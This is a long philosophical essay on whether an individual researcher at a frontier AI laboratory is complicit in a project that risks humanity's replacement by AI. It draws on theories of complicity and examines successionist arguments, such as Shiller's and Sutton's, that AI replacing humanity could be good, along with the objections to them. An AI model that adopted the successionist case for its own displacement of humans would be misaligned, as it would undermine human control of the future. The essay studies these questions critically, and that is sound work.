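# Complicity of individual researchers in projects that could end or replace humanity

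## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Complicity is blameworthy involvement in a wrong that somebody else plans and carries out. The getaway driver in a bank robbery is the textbook case, and an easy one because he knows what his friends are doing inside, there are only a few of them, and they need a driver. Large organisations are much harder for moral philosophers and courts to judge, because thousands of people may each contribute a small, harmless-looking piece of work to something terrible. The companies that build advanced AI may be organisations of this sort. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*.

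This report asks what one engineer or scientist is responsible for when many people together build something that could end humanity or replace it with AI systems. *Human replacement* means that AI systems take humanity's place, with humans either extinct or permanently without control of their future. This includes a world where people live comfortably but can never again decide anything important. The question is most pressing when the project's leaders have indicated that they could accept such an outcome.

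### An engineer and her laboratory

Suppose that an engineer, Lena, works at a frontier laboratory, that is, a company that builds the most capable AI models. It has 2,000 technical staff. Lena makes model training more efficient. Training is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data, and when Lena does her job well the laboratory gets a more capable model for the same money and the same chips. She does not decide what the models are for or when the company releases them. The laboratory's chief has told the staff that he would accept AI systems replacing humanity. He has not said that he is working towards it. Lena does not share his view, and she puts the chance that the project leads to replacement against people's will at 1%. (The last words leave out futures in which people knowingly choose AI successors, since it is in dispute whether that would be a wrong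 at all.)

Lena's estimate of 1% is low by industry standards. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI destroys all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Разрушенная лестница*. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, spoke in February 2025 of a 20% chance of "annihilation", according to TIME. These estimates are for AI as a whole, while Lena's is for one laboratory's project, so she could agree with Hubinger and still hold to her 1%. None of these numbers is a measured frequency, but Lena's matters because it is what she believes when she goes to work.

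About eight billion people are alive. If replacement meant that all of them died, a 1% chance of it would amount to 80 million expected deaths, or 40,000 for each of the 2,000 staff. Lena's part looks smaller given that there is a 99% chance the project leads to nothing of the kind, and that 1,999 colleagues would carry on if she resigned. Neither line of reasoning settles much, because each rests on an assumption that needs an argument. The first is that expected deaths can be divided among colleagues, and the second is that a small share in a terrible thing is itself a small thing.

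### Three kinds of project

Much depends on what a project's leaders want. Some might aim to replace humanity, some might accept replacement as a possible result of their work, and some oppose it but run the risk.

Clear cases of the first kind are hard to find. The nearest is perhaps Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he presented AI as the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe and held that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he writes that people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But he also speaks of AI and human flourishing together, and calling a development inevitable and welcome falls short of trying to remove humanity. He also does not head a frontier laboratory. The Trajectory's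 podcast episode *Richard Sutton* lists him as a professor at the University of Alberta and a research scientist at Keen Technologies. The podcast's host, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, is more explicit about the aim. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports his argument that the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, but he does not run a frontier laboratory either.

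The first kind seems to be very rare or absent as a declared purpose of a frontier laboratory, but the belief behind it is less rare. *Successionism* is the view that replacement of humanity by AI would be acceptable or good, and a person can hold it without working to bring replacement about. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher who does not speak for the company, as telling the Wall Street Journal that "the number of people who hold that belief is small" but that they occupy positions of great influence. The AI researcher David Krueger testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in a record on openparliament.ca, that people in the industry build these systems because they expect others to do so anyway, because they want money and, in some cases, because they want to see AI replace humanity. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay, gives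 a much larger estimate than Lanier's, saying that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced AI with the right values. All of these are impressions from people with a position in the argument, and none of them offers a count.

Musk has made the best-documented statement close to the second kind. In July 2025, at the demonstration of xAI's model Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, and would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025). He later told The Economist that humans were unlikely to still be in charge of AI in ten years, that he still expected abundance for everyone, and that his philosophy was "Let's enjoy the ride", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence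 in 5 years*.

Musk's remarks since then have been mixed. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, and he had long used the phrase "biological bootloader" to warn about humanity's part in the rise of machines. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that he had recast the phrase, so that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth might count as humanity's success. By early December he was declining to reduce humans to a bootloader. According to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he argued on engineering grounds that civilisation needs humans as a safety net because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. None of these statements is as blunt as what Lena's chief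 told his staff. Being reconciled to a bad result that one thinks improbable is weaker than saying that one would accept humanity's replacement.

Most heads of frontier laboratories who have spoken on the matter place themselves in the third group. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on 14 September 2026 that losing control of the future to AI would be "unacceptable" and that "we are unapologetically on Team Humanity", as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he has kept building towards it, which is what defines the group. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on social media that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Microsoft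 AI asks on its site how anyone will contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and admits that "we simply don't know what might emerge".

Anthropic's case shows that a leader and staff can disagree, or seem to outsiders to disagree. The news site Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI systems. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that the company disputed this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea" (reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). Even if the anonymous account were right, safely handing over some decisions is different from replacing humanity, unless people could never take those decisions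 back.

A leader's stated view of replacement may not show how he would act, so it helps to ask what he would do if someone offered him a way to remove the chance of it. A leader who wants replacement would refuse even if he had to give up nothing. One who merely accepts replacement might agree on those terms but would not slow the project down. An opponent would spend money and accept delay, though he too would refuse at some point, usually if he had to stop the project altogether. Altman's own account fits the opponent. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he wants laboratories to accept slower progress for the sake of safety, though he adds that "pacing" does not mean "stopping". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering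 projects during a push on security. That is a real sacrifice, though it may or may not be enough given the risk. A leader who said he opposed replacement but sacrificed nothing to prevent it would be hard to tell apart from Lena's chief.

### Principals, contributors and what they answer for

The *principal* is the person or group that plans and carries out the main wrong, called the *principal wrong*, to which others contribute. At Lena's laboratory, the principal would be the chief and whoever sets the project's direction with him. The principal wrong depends on the kind of project. If the leaders aim to replace humanity, it is the attempt to do so. If they accept replacement or only run the risk of it, the wrong would be exposing everyone alive to a danger they have not agreed to. In the third kind of project, where leaders only run the risk, it is debatable whether there is any wrong.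 That depends on the size of the risk, the precautions, and what would happen if this laboratory stopped and its rivals did not.

A *contributor* is anyone whose work helps the project along, whether or not they are to blame for it. Lena is one, and so is the cook in the company canteen. *Complicity* is blameworthy involvement in a wrong whose principal wrongdoer is someone else. A contributor is therefore not complicit if there is no such wrong, or if her involvement in it is blameless, for instance because her employer deceived her about the work.

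*Blameworthiness* means deserving moral blame, and it comes in degrees. *Liability* means being open to punishment or to a duty to repair the damage. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A manufacturer that has to pay for injuries from a defect nobody could have found is liable without being blameworthy. A person may also be blameworthy but not liable, for example after knowingly helping with something vile that no statute forbids. Liability is especially weak in Lena's case, because after human extinction there would be no courts, no victims to compensate and nobody to pay. The threat of liability can therefore help only before extinction occurs.

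A *duty* is something a person must do, or refrain from doing, to avoid acting wrongly. Blame concerns what someone has already done, while the duties that matter most here concern what she does next. Suppose that Lena had worked at the laboratory for five years before the chief made his announcement, with no reason to suspect his views. She might deserve no blame for those years and still have a duty to do something the next morning. By contrast, someone already deeply involved in a bad project may be the only person who can repair a fault in its safeguards, in which case her past complicity could be a reason to stay until she has repaired it.

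### The project's wrongness and hers

Whether a project is wrong does not settle whether everyone who works on it does wrong. A wrong project can have contributors who are too ignorant, coerced or remote from the work to deserve blame. An engineer on a permissible project can still act badly, for example by hiding a test result that would have alarmed her colleagues. She is responsible for that, but strictly speaking it is not complicity, because there is no principal wrong for her to share in.

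The two questions also call for different evidence. Judging the project requires knowing how likely disaster is, what good the technology might do and whether the leaders have a right to risk other people's lives, while judging Lena requires knowing what she did, what she believed at the time and what else she could have done. Altman himself has connected the two questions. He wrote in the September post that every frontier laboratory must give the public confidence that it acts responsibly, and that "there is no reason any of us should come to work if we cannot". Read literally, this sentence ties each employee's reason for working to the conduct of the whole company. It leaves open who decides whether the company has met this standard, and what an employee who thinks it has not owes for the work already done.

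The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, because many scientists there also worked on separate parts of something that could kill on an enormous scale. At least one of them, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience. The comparison fits Lena's case badly because a state ran the project, in wartime, to make a weapon with a known use. Lena works for a company that sells a product with many harmless uses, and the disaster she fears could happen without anyone ordering it.

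Anyone judging Lena, or Lena herself deciding what to do, has to settle several questions in order, because the later ones make little sense without some answer to the earlier ones.

1. Is there a principal wrong for her to share in, given that people disagree about whether replacement would be bad?
2. What did she contribute, as one of 2,000, and would the project have gone the same way without her?
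3. What did she know, and what did she take care not to find out?
4. How does chance bear on blame, if the likeliest result by far is that the disaster never comes?
5. How complicit is she, compared with the chief, with her colleagues on other teams and with the cook?
6. Should she stay, object or leave?

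## What makes a contributor an accomplice

Lena and the canteen cook are both contributors, but philosophers disagree about whether intention, causation or knowledge makes a contributor an accomplice. Lena can be an accomplice only if someone she helps does wrong, so we will assume for now that her chief does wrong by exposing people to the risk of replacement. Some people deny this, but their objection would clear everyone in the laboratory and doesn't depend on what Lena herself does.

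### Doing one's part in a joint act

In February 1945 hundreds of Allied bombers set fire to Dresden. So many crews took part that a crewman could say with some truth that he had no effect on how many people died. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) holds that every participant in the raid is still implicated in the firestorm, because each had a participatory intention, meaning that he intended to do his part in something a group does together.

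Kutz illustrates joint action with a picnic. One friend buys wine for it and another buys cheese, so each can say "we had a picnic" although neither brought it about alone. The airman can likewise say "we burned Dresden". *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer 2018) quotes the principle that a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in "the wrong they do or harm they cause". She is then accountable for what they do together, regardless of how much difference she made herself.

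Accountability in this sense is only a threshold, and it need not make anyone a murderer. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, thinks nobody should accuse the airmen of homicide, but they have a permanent moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. This connection calls for regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. An airman who did not care what had happened, because he had no effect on the number of deaths, would be morally defective.

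Lena certainly contributes to a joint act. Her methods are useless without other people's data and chips, and being one of 2,000 excuses her no more than the size of the raid excused the airman. But she can dispute how the joint act is described, because she intends to build a model, not to replace anyone. Most actions fit several descriptions, and people intend them under only some of these. Pauer-Studer points out that we can hardly let the accused choose the description, since they will tend to pick a flattering one.

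Kutz answers this defence with two examples. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it puts them into land mines as well as consumer goods. Kutz holds that the engineer has a participatory intention because he keeps working with the company, even if he is sceptical about its aims. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does university research funded by the US Defense Department on a technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there is unintelligible unless she shares, at some level, the department's goal, and that the best explanation of her disclaimer is that she already feels implicated.

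The last point is weak, since innocent people also protest when accused. Pauer-Studer objects more generally that Kutz makes complicity depend on psychology. Some people rationalise so well that they feel no strain between their work and their account of it. She would ask instead whether the account is coherent, given the rules and aims that make the organisation what it is. A basketball player can commit fouls, but he cannot reject the rules that define the game and remain a basketball player. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge, who could not coherently claim a professional identity independent of the institution that gave him his office. By this test, Lena's description of her job is coherent if the laboratory exists to sell useful models and the chief was voicing a private opinion. It is incoherent if he has built his acceptance of replacement into how the laboratory decides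 what to train and release. A mission statement would be poor evidence either way, because he can word it as he likes.

The description problem is less severe once we specify the wrong. The wrong assumed here is exposing people to danger, which the laboratory does by building and releasing the model. Lena need not want the danger to take part in this, just as the engineer need not want the land mines. If the wrong were replacing humanity, she would have no part in it, because nobody at the laboratory is doing that together with her. Her case still differs from Dresden, where the crews' shared plan was to bomb the city. The danger at her laboratory is a side effect of its plan, and most of the staff would remove it if they could. I therefore find Kutz's account most convincing for a laboratory that aims at replacement and whose staff know it, and less convincing for hers.

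Kutz separately discusses facilitation, in which one person helps with another's wrong without meaning to promote it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for expanding Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough for complicity. Atenasio (2018), in *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, thinks the leading theories of this kind never adequately explain why joining a group should make a person responsible for what its other members do.

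### Helping through someone else

A causal account avoids that difficulty by holding people responsible only for what their own actions cause, which can include other people's actions. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) argues that nobody can be implicated in a wrong without having made a difference to it. Principals and accomplices both make a difference, but accomplices do so through principals. If I pay a hitman to shoot my enemy, my payment causes the killing, but he is the killer and I am his accomplice. Calling me the killer would deny that he is a responsible agent. Lena likewise contributes through the chief. She makes training cheaper, so he can afford a more capable model, and he decides to build it.

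It is difficult to classify help that the principal did not need. Suppose someone lends tools to a burglar who would have got in without them, so the loan causes no extra burglary. Gardner still counts the lender as a contributor, because the burglar used the tools and they assisted him. He explains why this matters with the example of an arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. In Gardner's view, the competitors' deals that the dealer prevents do not cancel out the deals he makes, because he has to justify his own deals in a way that he does not have to justify theirs. He could appeal to the deals he prevented only if he had gone into the business to prevent them, and he went into it for money.

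Kutz has objected that this arithmetic counts too much as a contribution. If I hand a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one, I have also subtracted one murder and added another, but I have contributed nothing to the killing. Gardner could reply that a crowbar assists and a shirt does not. That seems right, but the argument then depends on what "assist" means, and it has to mean something other than changing whether the crime occurs. Katz, who writes about consumers, suggests a possible meaning. Even when an outcome is massively overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened without any one person's purchase, each purchase can be among its causes. Likewise, one airman's bombs can be among the causes of a fire that would have burned without them.

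Help that is never used is an even harder case. Suppose a man overhears burglars making plans and, without telling them, stands guard outside the shop, ready to shout a warning. No police come, so he never has to. Kutz would call him an accomplice. Gardner thinks a failed attempt to help may be wrong, but that it isn't complicity, just as a failed attempt at murder isn't murder. An engineer can easily end up in the lookout's position, because research often fails. If Lena spends two years on a training method and the laboratory shelves it, then on Gardner's account she is not an accomplice in what the laboratory did without it. A colleague who worked just as hard on a method that succeeded might be.

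In another respect, Gardner asks more of people than Kutz does. He thinks preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, so failing to prevent it can sometimes make a person an accomplice. We are usually excused because we are better placed to control our own conduct than other people's. How well placed someone is to prevent a wrong depends on where she is, what she knows and her relationship to the wrongdoer. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a safety test has less of an excuse than the cook on all three counts.

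Gardner also allows a contributor to justify her help before anyone classes her as an accomplice. The justification must have figured in her own reasoning. Lena could say that a more reckless laboratory would otherwise have got there first, but Gardner would not accept this if she took the job for the salary and thought of the rival later.

### Knowing what the work could serve

The physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin set a lower bar. *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) draws partly on experience of delivering emergency medicine in conflict zones, where aid workers may help people whose aims they detest. They argue that the least that could make someone morally responsible for complicity is that she contributed to another's wrong and "knew (or could and should have known)" that what she did could contribute to the other's action and that the action was wrong (Lepora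 and Goodin 2013, ch. 6). She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in anything with him.

Lepora and Goodin accuse Kutz of conflating participating with contributing. Participating in a project requires being part of it, but people can contribute from outside. A householder who gives a Boy Scout money contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. The United States could lend Britain ships for its war against Germany without entering the war. In a later précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they add that people who literally cooperate in a wrong are more than complicit. They are co-principals and bear full responsibility for the outcome. On this view, a Dresden crewman who joined in the wrong would be one of its principals, and so would Lena if she were a partner in the chief's wrong.

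Their case for dropping shared purpose rests on an example about a doctor. A wife wants to keep her husband drugged and asleep while she sees her lover, and she asks the doctor to prescribe the pills. If the doctor is the lover, he is obviously complicit. In a second version, he is a stranger to the affair who wants to study the drug. In a third, he knows her plan and writes the prescription for a huge fee. He would be delighted if she lost it on the way home and had to pay for another, so his purpose does not overlap with hers at all, yet he is still complicit. I think the example refutes the view that complicity requires a shared purpose, and it is uncomfortably close to the case of an engineer who dislikes her chief's opinions but works for the salary.

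Lena has always known that her work makes the laboratory's models more capable. The announcement taught her something new about the chief, which gave her reason to think that he was running the risk wrongly. She meets the condition from that day at the latest, or from an earlier date if she should have worked it out sooner, for example from the way he treated safety tests. A threat of dismissal would not take her below the threshold. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, classes an engineer who helps build an oppressive system because she would otherwise lose her job as a complicit collaborator. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint belongs to the same class, though nobody would blame him.

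It is hard to say where complicity ends. A cleaner who has heard about the chief's speech keeps the offices fit to work in. A company that makes chips for training models knows what they are for. Customers' subscriptions help fund the next model. If all of them are complicit, the term no longer distinguishes accomplices from other contributors.

Lepora and Goodin would reply that meeting the minimum only gives a person "a case to answer". They judge how bad her complicity is separately, with a formula that weighs several factors, and she may have an adequate defence. The cleaner's defence is simple, because his help is slight, he could do the same work in any office, and he has little means of judging what the chief is doing. The "should have known" condition also excludes many people, because a duty to find out depends on a person's position. I am not embarrassed to ask the chip maker for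 an answer, since it may well do more for the project than Lena does.

Complicity is harder to establish for customers. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, says that anyone who accuses shoppers of complicity must show that the shoppers are not themselves the principals and that they meet the conditions of a plausible account of complicity. Katz grants that a purchase contributes causally, but says it is still an open question whether so small a contribution should count. The same doubt applies to a subscription.

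Lepora and Goodin's reply works, but it requires a broader sense of "complicit" than most people use. They call someone complicit even if she turns out to have a full defence, whereas complicity as defined earlier is always blameworthy. Under the earlier definition, a contributor who meets their threshold has to explain herself, and she is an accomplice only if she fails to do so.

### Cooperation and its grades

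Centuries ago, Catholic moral theologians addressed the problem of counting too many people as accomplices by allowing that some help with wrongdoing is permissible. They call cooperation formal when the helper intends the wrong, and material when she contributes to it without intending it. Material cooperation is immediate if she takes part in the wrongful act itself. If she only supplies something the wrongdoer uses, it is proximate or remote, depending on how closely her help is connected with the act. Formal cooperation is never permissible, and immediate material cooperation almost never is. Proximate and remote material cooperation can be permissible for a serious enough reason, and closer help requires a weightier reason.

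Fear of losing one's position does not always excuse helping with a wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the proposition that a servant commits no mortal sin by knowingly lending his shoulders so that his master can climb through a window to ravish a virgin, if he acts for fear of serious harm such as being thrown out of the house. The servant does not share his master's aim, but he is closely involved in a grave wrong.

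Lena does not intend that anyone face the danger, so her cooperation is material. Its grade depends on what the principal wrong is. If the wrong is a future replacement of humanity, her help is remote, because a great deal has to happen first. If it is exposing people to danger now, by training and releasing the model, the engineers who run the training may be taking part in the wrongful act itself. Lena, who supplies them with better methods, would be a proximate cooperator and would need a weighty reason. The cook remains remote and needs only an ordinary reason, such as needing a job. I think this sorts the staff more sensibly than a single threshold could. The description problem returns, though, because someone who takes part in a wrongful act can always say that she intended it under a different description. Some theologians reject this excuse in immediate cases and treat the cooperation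 as formal by implication.

In *Professional Ethics and Complicity in Wrongdoing* (2008), the philosopher Gregory Mellema says that a person enables harm if the main wrongdoer's actions would not have produced it without her and she is aware that her actions may have this effect. She facilitates harm if she makes it more likely. Condoning harm does neither. *Gregory Mellema, Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Perrine's review of Mellema's 2016 book, reports that Mellema treats enabling as the most serious of the three and condoning as the least.

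It is unclear exactly what counts as enabling. According to Perrine, the book requires an enabler's action to be necessary only for the harm to occur in the particular way it did. Lena could easily meet that condition, since a model trained with her methods will differ in some way from one trained without them. She probably does not meet the 2008 condition, because the laboratory would have built something just as dangerous a little later. Another review of the book, *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, illustrates the same ambiguity with a man who sells an assassin a rifle when other dealers would have sold him a similar one. The seller makes a difference to the killing in one sense but not in another. It is safer to say that Lena facilitates, because cheaper training presumably makes a dangerous model more likely, if only slightly, whether or not anyone could have taken her place.

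Mellema differs most from the causal accounts on condoning. He takes from Thomas Aquinas a list of nine ways of becoming complicit, from commanding or counselling a wrong to keeping silent about it, and he thinks an employee can become complicit by saying nothing when a colleague boasts of a misdeed. So if Lena sat silently through the chief's speech, Mellema might count her silence as well as her work. He would not normally hold her responsible for the outcome just because she kept silent, though her silence might leave her with a moral taint. *On complicity and compromise* allows that someone who wilfully overlooks a wrong happening in front of him may fall short of complicity, because his involvement has no causal effect. But the disagreement may be smaller than it appears, because Mellema also suggests that when many powerful people condone wrongdoing they create a climate that makes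 it more likely, and in that case silence does facilitate wrongdoing. A chief who tells 2,000 people that he would accept their replacement and hears no objection has learned something about what they will tolerate.

### What would clear Lena

On all of these accounts, neither Lena's disagreement with her chief nor the fact that she has 1,999 colleagues is enough to clear her. She is also not complicit merely for working under a man with alarming opinions, if those opinions don't affect what the laboratory does. The accounts differ on what she would have to show in her defence.

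To answer Kutz, the researcher would have to show that what she helped to do was not itself the wrong. Gardner would ask whether the laboratory used her work and, if it did, whether she had a justification that she acted on at the time. Lepora and Goodin would ask what she knew and what she ought to have found out. A theologian would ask whether her reason for staying was serious enough to justify such close help. If the laboratory had shelved her method, Gardner would not consider her an accomplice, but Kutz still would. Lepora and Goodin might too, since they count contributions that are only potentially causal.

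Lepora and Goodin's threshold seems the most useful for an engineer deciding what to do, because she can apply it without first settling what the whole laboratory is doing together or waiting to see whether her method works. A great many people count as accomplices under it, and it gives little indication of how much blame any of them deserves. But if the chief is wrong to run the risk, Lena has had a case to answer at least since she went back to work the morning after his speech.

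## Whether there is complicity when people disagree that replacement is wrong

So far the assumption has been that Lena's chief is doing wrong, and he would presumably reject it. He might say that if AI systems would live better lives than people do, a project that could end in replacement is permissible, perhaps even admirable. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended versions of this view in print since the 1980s, so Lena cannot simply dismiss it as eccentric.

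### The case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a careful case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally important way, including consciousness and the capacity for joy. He also assumes the designers can leave out the defects that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that can't be satisfied.

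Shiller adds to these assumptions the moral principle that we ought to ensure later generations live much better lives when the sacrifice for us is fairly small, even if our choice affects who belongs to those generations. He argues from the reverse case. Most people think it wrong to damage the climate for our own benefit, even though many who suffer from the damage would never have been born under a different policy, because different couples would have had different children. The damage doesn't leave those particular people worse off than they would have been, so the wrong seems to be that we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller sees no good reason to condemn that choice and still feel free to pass up a much better future when it would require little sacrifice from us.

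Land and energy are finite, and the resources that keep a human alive might instead sustain artificial creatures whose lives go far better. Shiller thinks that once this is possible, the decent thing for humanity to do is to die out and leave them the resources. He doesn't call this an obligation, and he would let anyone who wanted children have them. He imagines each generation being smaller than the one before, with the last humans living in comfort among their artificial descendants.

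One objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of farmland. Another objection is that the world would lose some of its diversity. He answers that designers could make creatures more varied than people, and could also keep a few small human communities.

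Hans Moravec, a roboticist, presented AI systems as humanity's offspring in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Parents expect their children to outlive them and are glad to see them flourish. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the passage in which our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" and post-biological life takes over. Daniel Faggella, who advocates a "worthy successor", compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. The Vox newsletter *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that he asks why we shouldn't hand the flame to AI if AI could carry it much further.

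Richard Sutton's argument is partly a prediction that succession is inevitable, whether to AI or to humans augmented with it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Even if all four claims are right, they don't show that succession would be good or that anyone may hurry it along, just as the inevitability of death doesn't make murder permissible. But Sutton also thinks humanity's record is fairly bad, and he welcomes an age in which intelligent things come from design instead of reproduction. "Biological extinction, that's not the point", he says in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), because understanding and consciousness can go on without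 biological humans.

### The case against

Shiller doesn't propose killing eight billion people, which would be monstrous, and it is harder to say what would be bad about humanity dying out peacefully. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people are going to die even if humanity survives. The key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Many philosophers think this matters because of the number of flourishing lives still to come, but that doesn't answer Shiller if artificial lives can flourish too.

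A better place to look is *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017), which grounds our reasons to ensure humanity's survival in its final value, meaning that humanity is valuable for its own sake. But whether this counts against replacement depends on what "humanity" is. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes Frick's list of what makes humanity special, which includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history. She also imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. Human bodies would survive, but many of us would say that humanity had not. She observes that if humanity consists in such capacities and not in a species, it could continue without any humans. The philosopher Sauchelli similarly suggests that if some AIs could count as "us", their survival might mean that we had not gone extinct.

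Samuel Scheffler's argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) is open to a similar reply. He asks us to imagine living a normal life while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Many people would lose interest in their work, even though their own lives would be no shorter. Scheffler infers that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could provide this collective afterlife. They might do so for a mathematician, but they would be less of a comfort to a cancer researcher because they cannot get cancer.

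Much of the work on extinction concerns a world where nobody comes after us, so it doesn't apply easily to replacement. The conservative view associated with the philosopher G. A. Cohen does apply. It holds that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, not only to maximize the value in the world. For example, parents wouldn't trade their daughter for a happier child. People who value humanity in this way can accept that artificial creatures would have better lives and still reject replacement.

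Shiller regards such attachment to humanity as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. The comparison seems weak while the artificial creatures don't exist. Racism is objectionable largely because it denies people what others owe them, but when we decide not to create someone, nobody exists who has been denied anything. The comparison would be stronger if conscious AI systems existed and people treated them badly, but even then, treating them fairly would not require us to disappear.

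Another possibility is that AI systems would experience nothing. Shiller calls doubts about artificial minds very reasonable, especially the doubt that we could ever know whether we had created one. He adds that these doubts don't affect the moral question. That is true, but they matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to build. If AI systems do experience nothing and people act on Shiller's proposal, no one left on the planet will be able to enjoy anything.

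### A good outcome and a wrong way of reaching it

Someone can think a civilisation of happy AI systems would be better than ours and also think it wrong to kill people, or to decide for them, to bring it about. Shiller says his proposal does not justify forcing replacement on anyone. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, and called this very important. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, though their position still allows digital successors to replace humanity as we know it.

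In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause suffering or death to people now alive, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two reasons count under contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If she is right, a gradual extinction that everybody chose and that distressed nobody might not wrong anyone.

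Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to both her argument and Frick's, particularly to their assumptions about merely possible people. But if possible people have some claim to be born, it is hard to see why possible AI people would not, and opponents of replacement might not welcome that implication.

For a laboratory like Lena's, separating outcome from process removes most of the disagreement. The wrong there is exposing people to a danger they have not agreed to, and Lena's 1% already excludes futures in which people knowingly choose AI successors. Shiller and Frick could both consistently condemn the laboratory, since this objection doesn't require knowing how good the best outcome would be. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, objected in this way when Jacobin asked him about Sutton's views. He called it "playing dice with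 humanity's future" and thought it should be a crime.

Some disagreement would remain, because a person who cares only about the total amount of well-being would force replacement on people if the gain were large enough. It also isn't always clear what counts as forcing. *Gradual disempowerment* means that people lose influence step by step as AI systems take over work and decisions. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this could happen without violating anyone's property rights. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks solar panels and data centres will probably cover the entire surface of the Earth. If AI companies bought up farmland at the market price, each landowner might sell willingly, and people without land would still have nowhere to live.

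The essay is right that a rule against theft and violence would not prevent this. But a landowner who agrees to sell a field has not agreed that humanity should lose control of its future, and she couldn't agree to that on behalf of her neighbours. The process objection therefore has to cover decisions that people can only make together. This is awkward for Sutton, because his argument starts from the claim that humanity has no body through which it could make such decisions. If succession will happen whatever people want, it is unclear what making it voluntary would involve.

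### Acting while unsure

Lena may remain undecided after reading all this. She could then choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. To calculate it, she scores each option by how good or bad it would be according to each moral view she takes seriously, multiplies each score by her confidence in that view, and adds up the results for each option. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for cases where the moral views allow such scores and the scores can be compared across views.

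Suppose that Lena is 70% confident that replacement is a wrong, which she scores at −100, and 30% confident that it is a good, which she scores at *x*. Preventing replacement scores 0. The expected choiceworthiness of bringing it about is then

0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × *x* = 0.3*x* − 70.

This is above zero only if *x* is greater than 70 ÷ 0.3, or about 233. So being fairly open to successionism is not enough to justify helping. She would also have to believe that replacement would be more than twice as good if successionism is right as it would be bad if successionism is wrong. If she were 50% confident in each view, *x* would have to be greater than 100.

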